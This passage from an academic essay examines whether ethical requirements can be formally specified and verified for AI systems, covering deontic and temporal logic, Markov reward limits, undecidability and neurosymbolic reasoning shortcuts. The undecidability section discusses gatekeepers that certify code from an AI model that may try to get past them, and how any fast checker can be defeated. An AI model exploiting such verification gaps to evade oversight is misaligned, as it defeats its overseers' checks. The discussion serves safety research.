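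*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and argues, following Isaiah Berlin, that if human values are often incommensurable, no consistent utility function can represent them completely. It adds that training a model on principles in ordinary language doesn't solve the problem, because the principles don't determine which of them takes priority in each case. That seems right, but a system can act acceptably without representing our values completely. On one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are justified in choosing any option that is not worse than another. On that view, a program that scores Lisbon at 71 and Barcelona at 70 and books a holiday in Lisbon has done nothing wrong. It would be more troubling for a program to settle the student's choice by one point, since most people think such a decision calls for deliberation.

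### Leaving fairness to the courts

Courts often have to weigh things that have no common measure. European Union law generally prohibits practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, even unintentionally. But *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that such a practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Suppose a fire service uses a strength test that excludes more women than men. A court would have to consider how much strength the job needs, how many women the test excludes and whether a test that excludes fewer women would be enough.

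Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that no existing statistical measure can reliably capture "contextual equality", their term for the way judges assess discrimination case by case. Judges decide which groups to compare, how serious the disadvantage is, which evidence is relevant and what could justify the practice. Legislators deliberately avoided strict numerical thresholds, partly because the same disparity can be worse in a country where the group has suffered systemic injustice. A court can therefore find a hiring system discriminatory even if it passes a fairness test, as *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) notes. A system that puts a group at a disadvantage may also be lawful.

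This argument concerns European law as it stands and doesn't prove that fairness could never have a numerical definition. Legislators could adopt a threshold that a program could check, but they would lose the flexibility that Wachter and colleagues value. That flexibility also has drawbacks. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that courts have used contradictory tests and that companies may choose whichever measure suits them best.

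They propose standardising the evidence with a measure called conditional demographic disparity, which divides people into comparable categories and then compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of those accepted. A rule component could calculate this for every hiring round, but a judge would still decide whether the categories were appropriate and whether the employer had a good enough reason for any disparity.

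### Ranking, separate objectives and uncertainty

Engineers can deal with many conflicts by ranking duties, as in the architecture described by Charisi and colleagues. The program built by Dennis and colleagues puts people above robots, and compares outcomes for the robot only when moves are equally good for people. A ranking gives quick, predictable answers, but the higher duty always wins, however little is at stake. W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that moral duties don't work like this. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but not if the harm is a scratch and the promise is to collect a child from school.

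Ranking also fails when a single duty requires incompatible actions. Dennis and colleagues rank types of agent, so the two people approaching the hole count equally. Their program could treat each person as a separate type, but someone would then have to rank the people.

Another option is to keep the objectives separate. Wang describes a study that simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. For each policy, the researchers recorded deaths, differences in access between regions and how far the livers had to travel. They ruled out any policy if another did better on one measure and no worse on the others, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. This makes the trade-offs visible. It also avoids a limit of numerical reward, since weighted sums cannot reach some good compromises (*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, 2026).

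However, the method can leave many options. Wang points out that it can't even rank preventing the Holocaust above having a piece of cake, because each does better on one objective. When allocating livers, policymakers still have to decide how many extra deaths to accept for more equal access. The policy they choose then ranks patients as firmly as any single score would.

Designers can also represent uncertainty about which moral theory is right. A program might give utilitarianism a probability of 60% and a duty-based theory 40%, and choose the action with the best expected result. Someone has to set those probabilities and decide how to compare the theories' verdicts, such as how many broken promises are as bad as one death. Letting the theories vote raises a similar problem, and Eckersley notes that it doesn't escape the impossibility theorems either. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral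 Pluralism for AI*, criticises systems that contain several theories but apply only one to each decision. In Yaacov's example, a care-home resident with dementia resists essential treatment, and a good response has to consider safety, autonomy and empathy together.

Eckersley prefers to make the ranking of outcomes itself uncertain. The program could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. In the population proof, it would have to leave at least two pairs unranked, because if it left only one, the other comparisons would determine that pair's order. Alternatively, the program could give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking gets at least one of the proof's four comparisons wrong, so the four probabilities of error add up to at least 100%, and at least one is 25% or more. Uncertainty spreads the violations among the four conditions, so that the program doesn't always violate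 the same one, but it doesn't make the conditions compatible.

Wang argues that incommensurability is a different problem from uncertainty over theories, since experts could be certain that no exact set of weights is correct. Wang suggests giving a system several scoring models with slightly different weights. If every model ranks the same option first, the system chooses it. Otherwise, it treats the choice as hard. This fits the small-improvement argument, because a slightly higher salary need not make every model rank the same option first. But someone has to decide which range of weights is permissible, and with a wider range the system treats more choices as hard.

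The system then needs a rule for hard choices. Eckersley's suggestions include asking a person, choosing at random, looking for a better option and doing nothing, but none is ideal. Asking a person makes sense for a liver policy that officials can debate for months. Wang accepts that asking a person would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car, which might face many hard choices on a single journey. It would not have helped Winfield's robot either, unless someone could have answered within a few seconds.

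## What formal languages can express and what can be computed

When a formula misstates an ethical requirement, the requirement may be impossible to formalise, or the engineers may have chosen the wrong language. They can find out by trying another one. Researchers have shown that deontic logic, temporal logic and numerical rewards each misstate some fairly simple requirements, and in most of these cases a richer language or a larger vocabulary fixes the problem. Limits on computation are harder to avoid because they can remain even when the specification is perfect.

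### Chisholm's four sentences

Standard deontic logic, the oldest and best-known logic of obligation, adds an operator O, "it ought to be that", to ordinary logic. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, and permitted if its opposite is not. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, set out its principles, of which three matter here:

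- If p → q ought to be true and p ought to be true, then q ought to be true.
- Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a case that this logic cannot handle. It consists of four sentences about a man whose neighbours need help:

1. He ought to go and help them.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
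3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, since it applies only if he has failed in the duty to go. In ordinary English the four sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. With g for "he goes" and t for "he tells them", the closest translation is:

1. Og
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O¬t
4. ¬g

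The first two lines imply Ot, so he ought to tell them. The last two imply O¬t, so he ought not to tell them. These obligations contradict each other in this logic, and a contradiction makes everything obligatory. A rule component that reasoned this way could conclude that the man ought to harm his neighbours.

Rewriting the second line as g → Ot removes the contradiction. But an "if" statement in ordinary logic is true whenever its first part is false, so the new line follows from the fact that he does not go, as does "if he goes, he ought to insult them". Rewriting the third line as O(¬g → ¬t) has a similar drawback, because the new line follows from the duty to go. Every translation therefore either is contradictory or makes one of the sentences redundant.

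Hatschka and colleagues also discuss a simpler case, in which a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A white fence is a fence, so by the third principle a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which the first rule forbids. Self-driving cars would have the same problem, because a duty to leave a note for the owner of a car they have hit would imply a duty to have hit that car.

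One repair is to treat "A is obligatory given B" as a single unit, written O(A/B), instead of building it from O and an ordinary "if". Hatschka and colleagues instead used answer set programming, in which a solver generates possible combinations of facts and duties, discards the inconsistent ones and keeps those with the lowest penalties. A combination gets one penalty if it includes a fence and a second if there is no duty to make that fence white. Another rule allows a fence of any colour if the cottage is by the sea. The program gave the expected answers, partly because its designers deliberately left out some of the standard logic's principles. They also used the method as a shield for a program that plays a version of Pac-Man with added "ethical" rules. The shielded program scored about as well as earlier systems and, in their view, behaved more ethically.

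Chisholm's sentences are therefore a problem for one logic, and do not show that contrary-to-duty obligations resist formal specification. Engineers still have to decide how large each penalty should be, but this is difficult because duties conflict, not because of the form of the sentences.

### The dispute over temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, the language of the speed-limit formula, has no operator for "ought". It describes runs, with G for "at every moment from now on" (the same operator as □) and F for "now or at some later moment". Engineers state a norm by writing a formula that is true of the runs they want. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that this may misrepresent real norms, using a fictional privacy act modelled on Australian law:

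- Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company with no court order collects both personal and medical information, notices its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. This excuses its collection of the personal information. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so it also had no right to collect medical information, and nothing excuses that second offence. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all of them agreed.

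Let A mean that the company collects personal information, B that it destroys it unread, C that it has a court order, and D that it collects medical information. Governatori expressed prohibitions with G, so that "A is forbidden" became "A never happens". In deontic logic, permission is the absence of a prohibition, and "it is not the case that A never happens" is equivalent to FA. "A is permitted" therefore became "A happens at some point". This gave four formulas:

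- ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- C → FA
- G¬A → G¬D
- FA → FD

Governatori introduced the operator ⊗ for compensation. The first formula requires that, without a court order, either A never happens or B later compensates for it.

The company satisfies all four formulas. It destroyed the personal information, so the first is true. It had no court order, so the second is true. The third is meant to ban medical collection whenever personal collection is banned, but it applies only if personal information is never collected, and the company did collect it. The fourth is true because both kinds of collection happened. The company therefore counts as compliant under the formulas, although every lawyer thought it had broken the law.

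Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the translation was at fault and not the language. "Permitted" does not mean "will happen". A driver who is permitted to turn left may go straight on. They sorted all possible runs into three groups with ordinary temporal formulas:

- Fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
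- Violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB)))

In a fully compliant run, no one ever collects information without a court order. In a weakly compliant run, someone collects personal information without an order at least once but always destroys it later, and no one collects medical information without an order. In a violating run, someone without an order collects medical information, or collects personal information that is never destroyed. Every run belongs to exactly one group. The company collected medical information without an order, so its run is a violation, as the lawyers said.

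This shows that temporal logic can separate lawful from unlawful conduct in the example, which Governatori had not quite denied. In the original paper, he concedes that the paradox discredits only one formalisation, not the whole language, but he dismisses formulas built from runs that people have already sorted, because people must first work out which norms apply and when. That criticism is partly fair. The three formulas don't contain the word "permitted", because Alechina and colleagues worked out for themselves that permission to collect personal information means having a court order. If parliament later allowed collection with the person's consent, the act's third section could stay the same, but someone would have to revise every C in the formulas. A program that reasoned about permissions could derive the change.

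Formulas like these are still useful, because people have to interpret the act only once, and a monitor can then check the records of thousands of companies without anyone sorting the companies first. A hybrid design could also use both languages, with a deontic reasoner to work out what the law permits and temporal formulas to check what happened. The reasoner would need a better logic than standard deontic logic, in which Governatori says the paradox is easy to reproduce. The compensated violation leads to a situation that is still more or less legal, so if "permitted" means "true in at least one legal situation", the violation counts as permitted.

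The reply has one practical weakness, which its authors point out. FB sets no deadline. A company that has kept illegally collected data for ten years may still destroy it tomorrow, so no finite log can prove that the company broke this part of the rule.

### Tasks that no reward can express

A system trained by reinforcement learning receives its requirements as numerical rewards. Under Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. This reward is usually Markov, meaning it depends only on the current situation and action (and sometimes the next situation), not on anything earlier.

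*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. In one of the paper's definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses it if those policies all earn the highest total and every other policy earns less. In the counterexample, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state.

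To give the example some moral content, suppose a town's purchasing program awards a cleaning contract and a catering contract in turn, over and over. Each time it picks firm 1 or firm 2, and fairness requires that each firm gets one of the contracts. Let x₁ be the total reward that the program earns over time from always giving the cleaning to firm 1, and x₂ the total from always giving it to firm 2. Let y₁ and y₂ be the same for catering. The four policies then earn:

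| Cleaning | Catering | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Yes | x₁ + y₂ |
| Firm 2 | Firm 1 | Yes | x₂ + y₁ |
| Firm 1 | Firm 1 | No | x₁ + y₁ |
| Firm 2 | Firm 2 | No | x₂ + y₂ |

The two acceptable totals add up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The town therefore cannot choose numbers that make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies tie for the highest total, all four tie. This is because the reward for a catering decision cannot depend on who got the cleaning.

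Such tasks are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting they tested, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. Their algorithm efficiently finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment or shows that none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments and still have no single reward that works in both.

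*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) identifies three broad classes of task that Markov rewards mostly cannot express. The first consists of tasks that combine several objectives in any way other than a weighted sum. These include strict rankings, such as "safety first, then speed", which Markov rewards cannot express except in trivial cases. However much weight engineers give to safety, a large enough gain in speed can outweigh a small enough loss of safety. Markov rewards also cannot express the task of maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold.

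The second class is risk aversion. A cautious agent may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by transforming the total reward so that each additional unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can reproduce the standard transformations, at least if the agent discounts each future step by no more than half, which is almost always true in practice.

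The third class is modal tasks, which are about what remains possible. "You should always be able to return to the start" requires a robot to keep the option of returning, even if it never uses it. In a known building, engineers could list every position from which the robot can get back and penalise the others. But no single reward expresses the task in every building, and engineers often use reinforcement learning because they lack a full map. Linear temporal logic has a similar gap because it describes only what actually happens. Computation tree logic, which describes branching futures, can express many requirements of this kind.

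The claim that almost no task in these classes is expressible depends on a demanding definition. Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank every policy correctly. If a task only specifies which policy should rank highest, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward will express it. They prefer the stricter definition because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre ones correctly. That is a good reason when engineers rely on the reward alone, but it matters less if a shield blocks unacceptable actions whatever the policy has learned.

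Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. A goal qualifies if and only if its preferences satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: any two options can be compared.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, by a coin toss for example, never changes which is better.
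- Continuity: if one option is best and another worst, some gamble between them is exactly as good as an option in the middle.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same first step before two possible futures can shrink the difference in value between them, but never reverse it.

The purchasing program violates the last axiom because giving firm 2 the catering is better if the first step was to give firm 1 the cleaning, and worse otherwise.

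Enlarging the state fixes this. If the program's description of its situation includes who got the last cleaning contract, the town can give a reward of 1 whenever the catering goes to the other firm. The reward is still Markov, because the state now includes the relevant history. Bowling and colleagues note that the same repair works for an example of risk aversion, in which the agent needs to know how much it has already earned. So in these cases, the requirement could be specified once the state had the vocabulary for it. But engineers have to know which facts about the past matter, and rewards that depend on the whole history become much harder to learn as the history grows.

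A longer memory does not help with limits on average risk, because these limits apply to an average over all the journeys that might happen. Suppose a car should travel as fast as possible while causing no more than two expected collisions per million journeys. Driving style A averages 50 km/h with two collisions, style B 70 km/h with three, and style C 30 km/h with one. A is better than B, because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose the car tosses a coin before each journey to choose between C and one of the other styles. Mixing A with C gives 40 km/h and 1.5 collisions, while mixing B with C gives 50 km/h and exactly two. Both mixtures are within the limit and the one with B is faster, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

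Regulators often set limits on risk, and an engineer who has to meet one needs a language that can state it, even if the limit violates independence. Some decision theorists would call such a goal irrational and say that a reward function is right to exclude it. Completeness is just as open to question. Anyone who thinks that neither option facing Sartre's student was better, and that the two were not equally good, will reject it.

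Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, state norms in a separate formula instead of building them into the reward. The reward covers only the robot's mission, such as getting a person's medication, shower and breakfast done quickly. The formula is written in a logic that combines obligation with probability, so it can require, for instance, that the robot reaches its goal and avoids a hazard with at least a given probability. Their algorithm searches for the policy that earns the most reward among those that satisfy the formula. It may return a policy that no small change would improve, even if a better one exists, and so far they have illustrated it only on small models.

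### From the halting problem to moral judgement

A requirement that someone has stated exactly may still be impossible to check. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. This is the halting problem. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses it to argue that machines that infer their moral principles from data cannot be moral agents. The argument is roughly this:

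1. A moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every situation, and in time.
2. A machine reaches moral decisions by computing whether an action has some moral property and is consistent with its earlier commitments.
3. To guarantee that it always decides, a separate checking program would have to predict whether each of these computations will stop.
4. By Turing's theorem, no such checking program can exist.
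5. Nobody can therefore guarantee that the machine will always decide, so it is not a moral agent.

Passamonti illustrates this with a military drone that is about to strike an airbase when civilians gather near the target. If the drone's software never finishes computing, the drone will carry out the strike without the software having reached a decision.

The fourth step misapplies the theorem. Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, but this leaves room for proving that a particular program will stop, and programmers often can. For example, a monitor that compares each entry in a log with the speed limit stops when it reaches the end of the log. A standard feed-forward neural network carries out a fixed number of operations on each input. If the drone's software made each decision with one pass through such a network, it would always finish,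 even though it had learned everything from data. Passamonti's conclusion is supposed to hold for any kind of model, so this is a serious counterexample.

A timer would also solve the problem, since the drone could abort the strike unless its software confirmed the target within two seconds. The example is alarming because the drone's designers chose to make it strike by default. A timer doesn't make the decision a good one, but the argument was about whether the machine would decide at all.

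### Certifying programs that someone else wrote

Undecidability is a more serious problem for someone who has to approve programs without controlling how they are written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines a universal alignment verifier as an algorithm that decides, for any program, whether its behaviour belongs to a given set of safe behaviours. Rice's theorem, an extension of Turing's result, implies that no such algorithm exists unless the set contains every possible behaviour or none.

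*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper who must decide whether to run small programs written by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper knows the rules, can read the code and has unlimited time, but can approve or reject a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The paper treats three rules separately: never perform a forbidden operation, called "opening the safe"; never let a published report depend on a secret; and eventually answer every request.

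Violations of the first rule are easy to prove, because anyone can run an unsafe program until it opens the safe. But no system of checkable evidence can certify every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one. The proof uses programs of the form "solve this puzzle, then open the safe", which are safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. One such program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote. For the other two rules, the evidence can't cover every violation either. Someone waiting for an answer cannot tell a program that will never reply from a slow one, and nobody could prove that the company in the privacy example would never destroy its data.

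Pérez-Acle points out that all three rules can be stated briefly and exactly in ordinary arithmetic. They can therefore be specified, but there is no general method for checking them. "Never treat a resident cruelly" has a different problem, because nobody knows what formula would express it.

Questions about what a program does within a time limit are decidable. To find out whether a program opens the safe in its first million steps, the gatekeeper can run it for a million steps in a sandbox, where it can do no damage. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in every case. Someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, opening the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and doing nothing otherwise. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act within the time limit, its verdict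 is wrong. A faster checker therefore has to make mistakes or leave some programs undecided.

Checking a neural network of fixed size is decidable, but it can still be impractical. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers networks with only four neurons in each layer. For these networks, deciding whether any input from a given region produces an output in another given region, such as a set of dangerous commands, is NP-complete. A dangerous input is easy to verify once found, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that proving a highly flexible system safe on all inputs is similarly hard, and concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". This conclusion does not follow, because a problem of this kind is decidable and a hard worst case does not make every system hard to check. Großmann (2026),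 in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects many results of this type and adds that they do not rule out verifying restricted systems.

The results differ mainly in what they quantify over:

| Result | What it covers | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | Every program and every input | No single method can tell which programs will stop |
| Rice's theorem | Every program, and any property of its behaviour that some programs have and others lack | No single method can tell which programs have the property |
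| Pérez-Acle, no time limit | Every program in a general-purpose language | No checkable evidence can clear all the safe programs and no unsafe ones |
| Pérez-Acle, limit of T steps | The first T steps of every program | A perfect checker exists, but on some programs it needs roughly T steps |
| *Iterated Narrow Networks* | Every feed-forward network of width four, and all inputs in a region | A checker exists, but no known one is fast on every network |
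| Yao | Highly flexible systems and all their inputs | Proving safety is very hard in the worst case |

None of these results is about one particular car, lending program or care robot.

### Smaller languages, deadlines and human limits

Engineers can avoid undecidability in a rule component by choosing a language in which a program can answer every question within a known number of steps. Checking the speed limit, for example, takes one comparison per log entry. Engineers also don't have to certify the learned component in advance. A shield that uses its model of the environment to check each proposed action has to check only that action, so it can work even if no one can predict what the learned policy will propose next.

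A gatekeeper could similarly accept only programs with loops of fixed length and no access to the safe. It would refuse some harmless programs but admit no dangerous ones. Pérez-Acle recommends something close to this, a checkable list that includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that most hard cases are ones somebody designed to be hard. That is reassuring for a program that helps to schedule hospital appointments, but less so for a gatekeeper whose programs come from an assistant that may be trying to get past it.

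Adding a deadline can also make violations provable. If the privacy act required companies to destroy illegally collected data within 30 days, a log could prove a violation on the thirty-first day. This changes the requirement, but arguably for the better, since a requirement with no deadline gives little protection to the people whose data the company holds.

Limiting how far ahead a system looks is a more serious problem, because harm can come later. A car that plans eight seconds ahead may avoid every collision and still stop where it will block a fire engine five minutes later. Looking further ahead quickly multiplies the possibilities. With ten possible actions each second, there are 10⁸ sequences of actions over eight seconds and 10²⁰ over twenty. Good software uses shortcuts to avoid trying them all, but these may miss the sequence that matters. A proof that a car is safe over a bounded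 horizon is still valuable, but it doesn't prove that the car does no harm.

People face the same limits. A human reviewer who had to approve the Goldbach program would be stuck too, and doctors are licensed without their judgement being verified for every possible patient. Passamonti claims that a human drone operator would always reach a decision, even if only to continue, but gives no evidence. People sometimes freeze, and an operator who freezes also lets the strike go ahead. Turing's theorem applies to human thought if thought is a kind of computation. If thought involves something else, someone would have to show that this makes people better at deciding in time.

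Undecidability is therefore a poor reason to prefer human judgement to written rules. But worst cases matter more for software. An error in one driver's judgement affects that driver's journeys, while an error in a program can be present in a million cars at once. Anyone who discovers the error can also trigger it repeatedly until the manufacturer releases a fix.

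## Formal rules that depend on learned concepts

A self-driving car might have to obey the rule "do not endanger a pedestrian", which engineers could write as

□ (pedestrian_ahead ∧ danger → brake)

The formula is exact, and a program can check it almost instantly. But the program works from a neural network's output, not from the camera image itself. The network might give pedestrian_ahead a probability of 0.9 and danger a probability of 0.2. In a hybrid design like this, training determines what the predicates in a human-written rule respond to. If the network outputs low probabilities while someone is stepping off the kerb, the car doesn't brake, and its log shows no violation.

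The general difficulty is called the symbol grounding problem. Wagner and d’Avila Garcez, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, describe grounding as a chain from things in the world, through internal representations, to symbols. For a predicate like over_limit, a programmer controls most of that chain, because the program compares a speedometer reading with a stored number. For pedestrian_ahead, the middle of the chain is a trained network, and naming an output "pedestrian" doesn't make it respond to pedestrians. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, warn that engineers easily assume the name guarantees this, because in ordinary logic programming a symbol's name usually matches its meaning.

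Formal guarantees also depend on learned concepts. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that a guarantee covers what people wanted only if the formula captures their requirement and the network's outputs match the meaning of the symbols. For example, engineers might prove that a car always brakes when two network outputs, pedestrian_ahead and danger, are true. The proof protects pedestrians only to the extent that those outputs correctly identify pedestrians and danger.

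### Right answers from wrong concepts

A network can miss a pedestrian in heavy rain. Engineers expect such errors and can measure them. A reasoning shortcut is harder to notice because the system satisfies every rule and gives the right final answer even though its learned concepts have the wrong meanings.

Shortcuts arise from the way engineers usually train these systems. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so they often label only the final answer, such as "stop" or "go". The network then learns whatever concepts make the rules produce that answer.

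Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with the task of adding two handwritten digits. Suppose every training example shows either a 4 and a 5, labelled 9, or a 3 and a 2, labelled 5. The network is supposed to learn to recognise each digit, but it could instead read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. The first pair then becomes 3 + 6 = 9 and the second becomes 1 + 4 = 5, so both answers are right although every digit is wrong.

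Adding different pairs would change this, but adding more pictures of the same two pairs would not, however many there were. If engineers add a pair of 5s labelled 10, the network has to read 5 as 5, and therefore 4 as 4. If they also add a 5 and a 3 labelled 8, it has to read 3 as 3, and therefore 2 as 2.

Networks can take cruder shortcuts when supervision is weaker. Marra and colleagues describe a version in which the network receives images of three digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by classifying every image as 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes these trivial solutions from ones where the network learns a definite but unintended interpretation.

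In the driving example, even a complete set of data can fail. The rule is

stop ↔ (pedestrian ∨ red_light)

where ∨ means "or". Three situations require the car to stop: a pedestrian, a red light, or both. Because the rule gives the same answer for all three, the network can output any of them in place of any other. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign concepts to the three situations, and only one is correct. All 27 give the right decision on every possible image, so footage labelled only "stop" or "go" can't distinguish them, however much of it there is.

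With some rules, a system can get every answer right only if it has learned the right concepts. For example, if two yes-or-no concepts have the values 0 or 1, the formula 2 × first + second gives a different answer for each combination. Ethical rules rarely have this property, since they typically sort a huge range of situations into only two categories, permitted and forbidden.

The design of the network also affects whether shortcuts remain. Marconato and colleagues note that none remain if the network reads each digit separately and the training set covers the full addition task. Separating concepts is harder in a street scene, where pedestrians and traffic lights appear in the same image.

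A network may not learn a shortcut even when one is possible. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications, though researchers have found them in many benchmarks.

### When the rules change

Suppose a network outputs red_light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. An ordinary car using it stops at the right times. Engineers then install the same network in an ambulance and add a rule that the ambulance may proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road. When a pedestrian steps out during an emergency, the network outputs red_light but not pedestrian, so the rule component applies the exception and the ambulance drives on.

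The new rule and the reasoning from it are correct, and the network hasn't changed, but the exception requires a distinction that the old rule didn't. This is a particular worry for ethical requirements because engineers keep adding exceptions to them, and each one may depend on a distinction that the network never learned.

If the rules never change, the shortcut may do little harm. Marconato and colleagues accept that it doesn't matter when people only want accurate decisions that comply with the rules. But people often want more from a hybrid design, such as correct explanations. If the car stopped for a pedestrian, it would report a red light as the reason, which would mislead anyone investigating an accident. The error can also spread if engineers later train the network to recognise stop signs, because it may merge them with its corrupted concept of a red light.

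### Shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem

Engineers would like to know before training whether their rules allow shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this as a constraint satisfaction problem, like a sudoku. The network's outputs are the empty cells, the concepts are the values that can go in them, and the rules are the constraints. Every way of filling the cells that satisfies the constraints is a valid mapping from outputs to concepts. One is the intended mapping, and any others are shortcuts.

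In the first example, a network has four outputs, which should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order. The rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two to add up to 3. If each value appears exactly once, eight mappings satisfy the rules. Only one is the intended mapping, so the other seven are shortcuts. For example, the network can swap 1 and 2 without breaking a rule.

Such shortcuts come from symmetry in the rules. A symmetry is a way of relabelling the concepts that turns every valid mapping into another valid one. Takemura and colleagues prove that if any swap of two concepts turns one valid mapping into another, the rules can't be free of shortcuts. However, rules that prevent all such swaps can still allow shortcuts. Suppose a network has to learn the phases of a traffic light, and the only rule is that green leads to amber, amber to red, and red to green. Swapping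 two colours breaks the order, but moving every colour on by one preserves it. A network could therefore call every red light green and still satisfy the rule. Takemura and colleagues use numbers to show the same structure. Once the meaning of one phase is fixed, the rule determines the other two.

Their complexity results are less encouraging:

- Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Someone who finds a shortcut can verify it quickly, but no known method quickly rules out all shortcuts in every case.
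- Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is generally thought to be harder still.
- Finding the smallest repair from a list of possible extra constraints is NP-hard.

These are worst cases. In practice, when Takemura and colleagues tested eight benchmark tasks, each search took about half a second or less. The four tasks with handwritten digits had between 1 and 35 shortcuts, and fixing the meaning of one or two outputs removed them all. In both driving tasks, the search reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. A step-by-step repair method failed on one of them and succeeded on the other only after people had fixed the meaning of all 21 outputs, so the rules contributed nothing to the grounding. The researchers used only a few synthetic examples for these tasks, and a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts.

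Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found that the definition of symmetry doesn't suit every task because it applies one relabelling to every output. This works for digits but not for a scene whose objects have colours, shapes and materials, because "red" and "cube" are values of different attributes. On one such benchmark, forcing the definition to fit made 90.91% of pairs of solutions look unrelated by any symmetry. When Xu allowed each attribute its own relabelling, the figure was 0%. The correction affects how engineers should group and explain shortcuts, but rules can still have several solutions.

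Xu also checked the corrected theory against trained networks. In a set of arithmetic tasks, all 94 observed shortcuts occurred where the product of the digits was zero, which makes sense because once one digit is 0, the other can be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as zero, the shortcuts moved accordingly. None occurred at the 48 answers that the theory had certified, or at 12 others where a weaker kind of ambiguity was possible. However, Xu observed 9.4 shortcuts per training run, and ordinary misreadings would have produced about 6.2 by chance, so many of the apparent shortcuts may have been perception errors that happened not to affect the answer.

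### How well the remedies work

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the answers, but labelling only some of the concepts can achieve little. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested this on a digit-addition task with a restricted set of pairs, labelling every picture of a 4 or a 9. They measured concepts by F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases the network finds, and has a maximum of 1. With these labels alone, three hybrid systems scored 0.01, 0.12 and 0.22. When the researchers also rewarded the network for using the whole range of concepts, two of the systems rose to 0.96 and 0.98, but the third reached only 0.31.

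In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations. Engineers could generate the labels with a large pretrained model, but its mistakes would then enter the training data.

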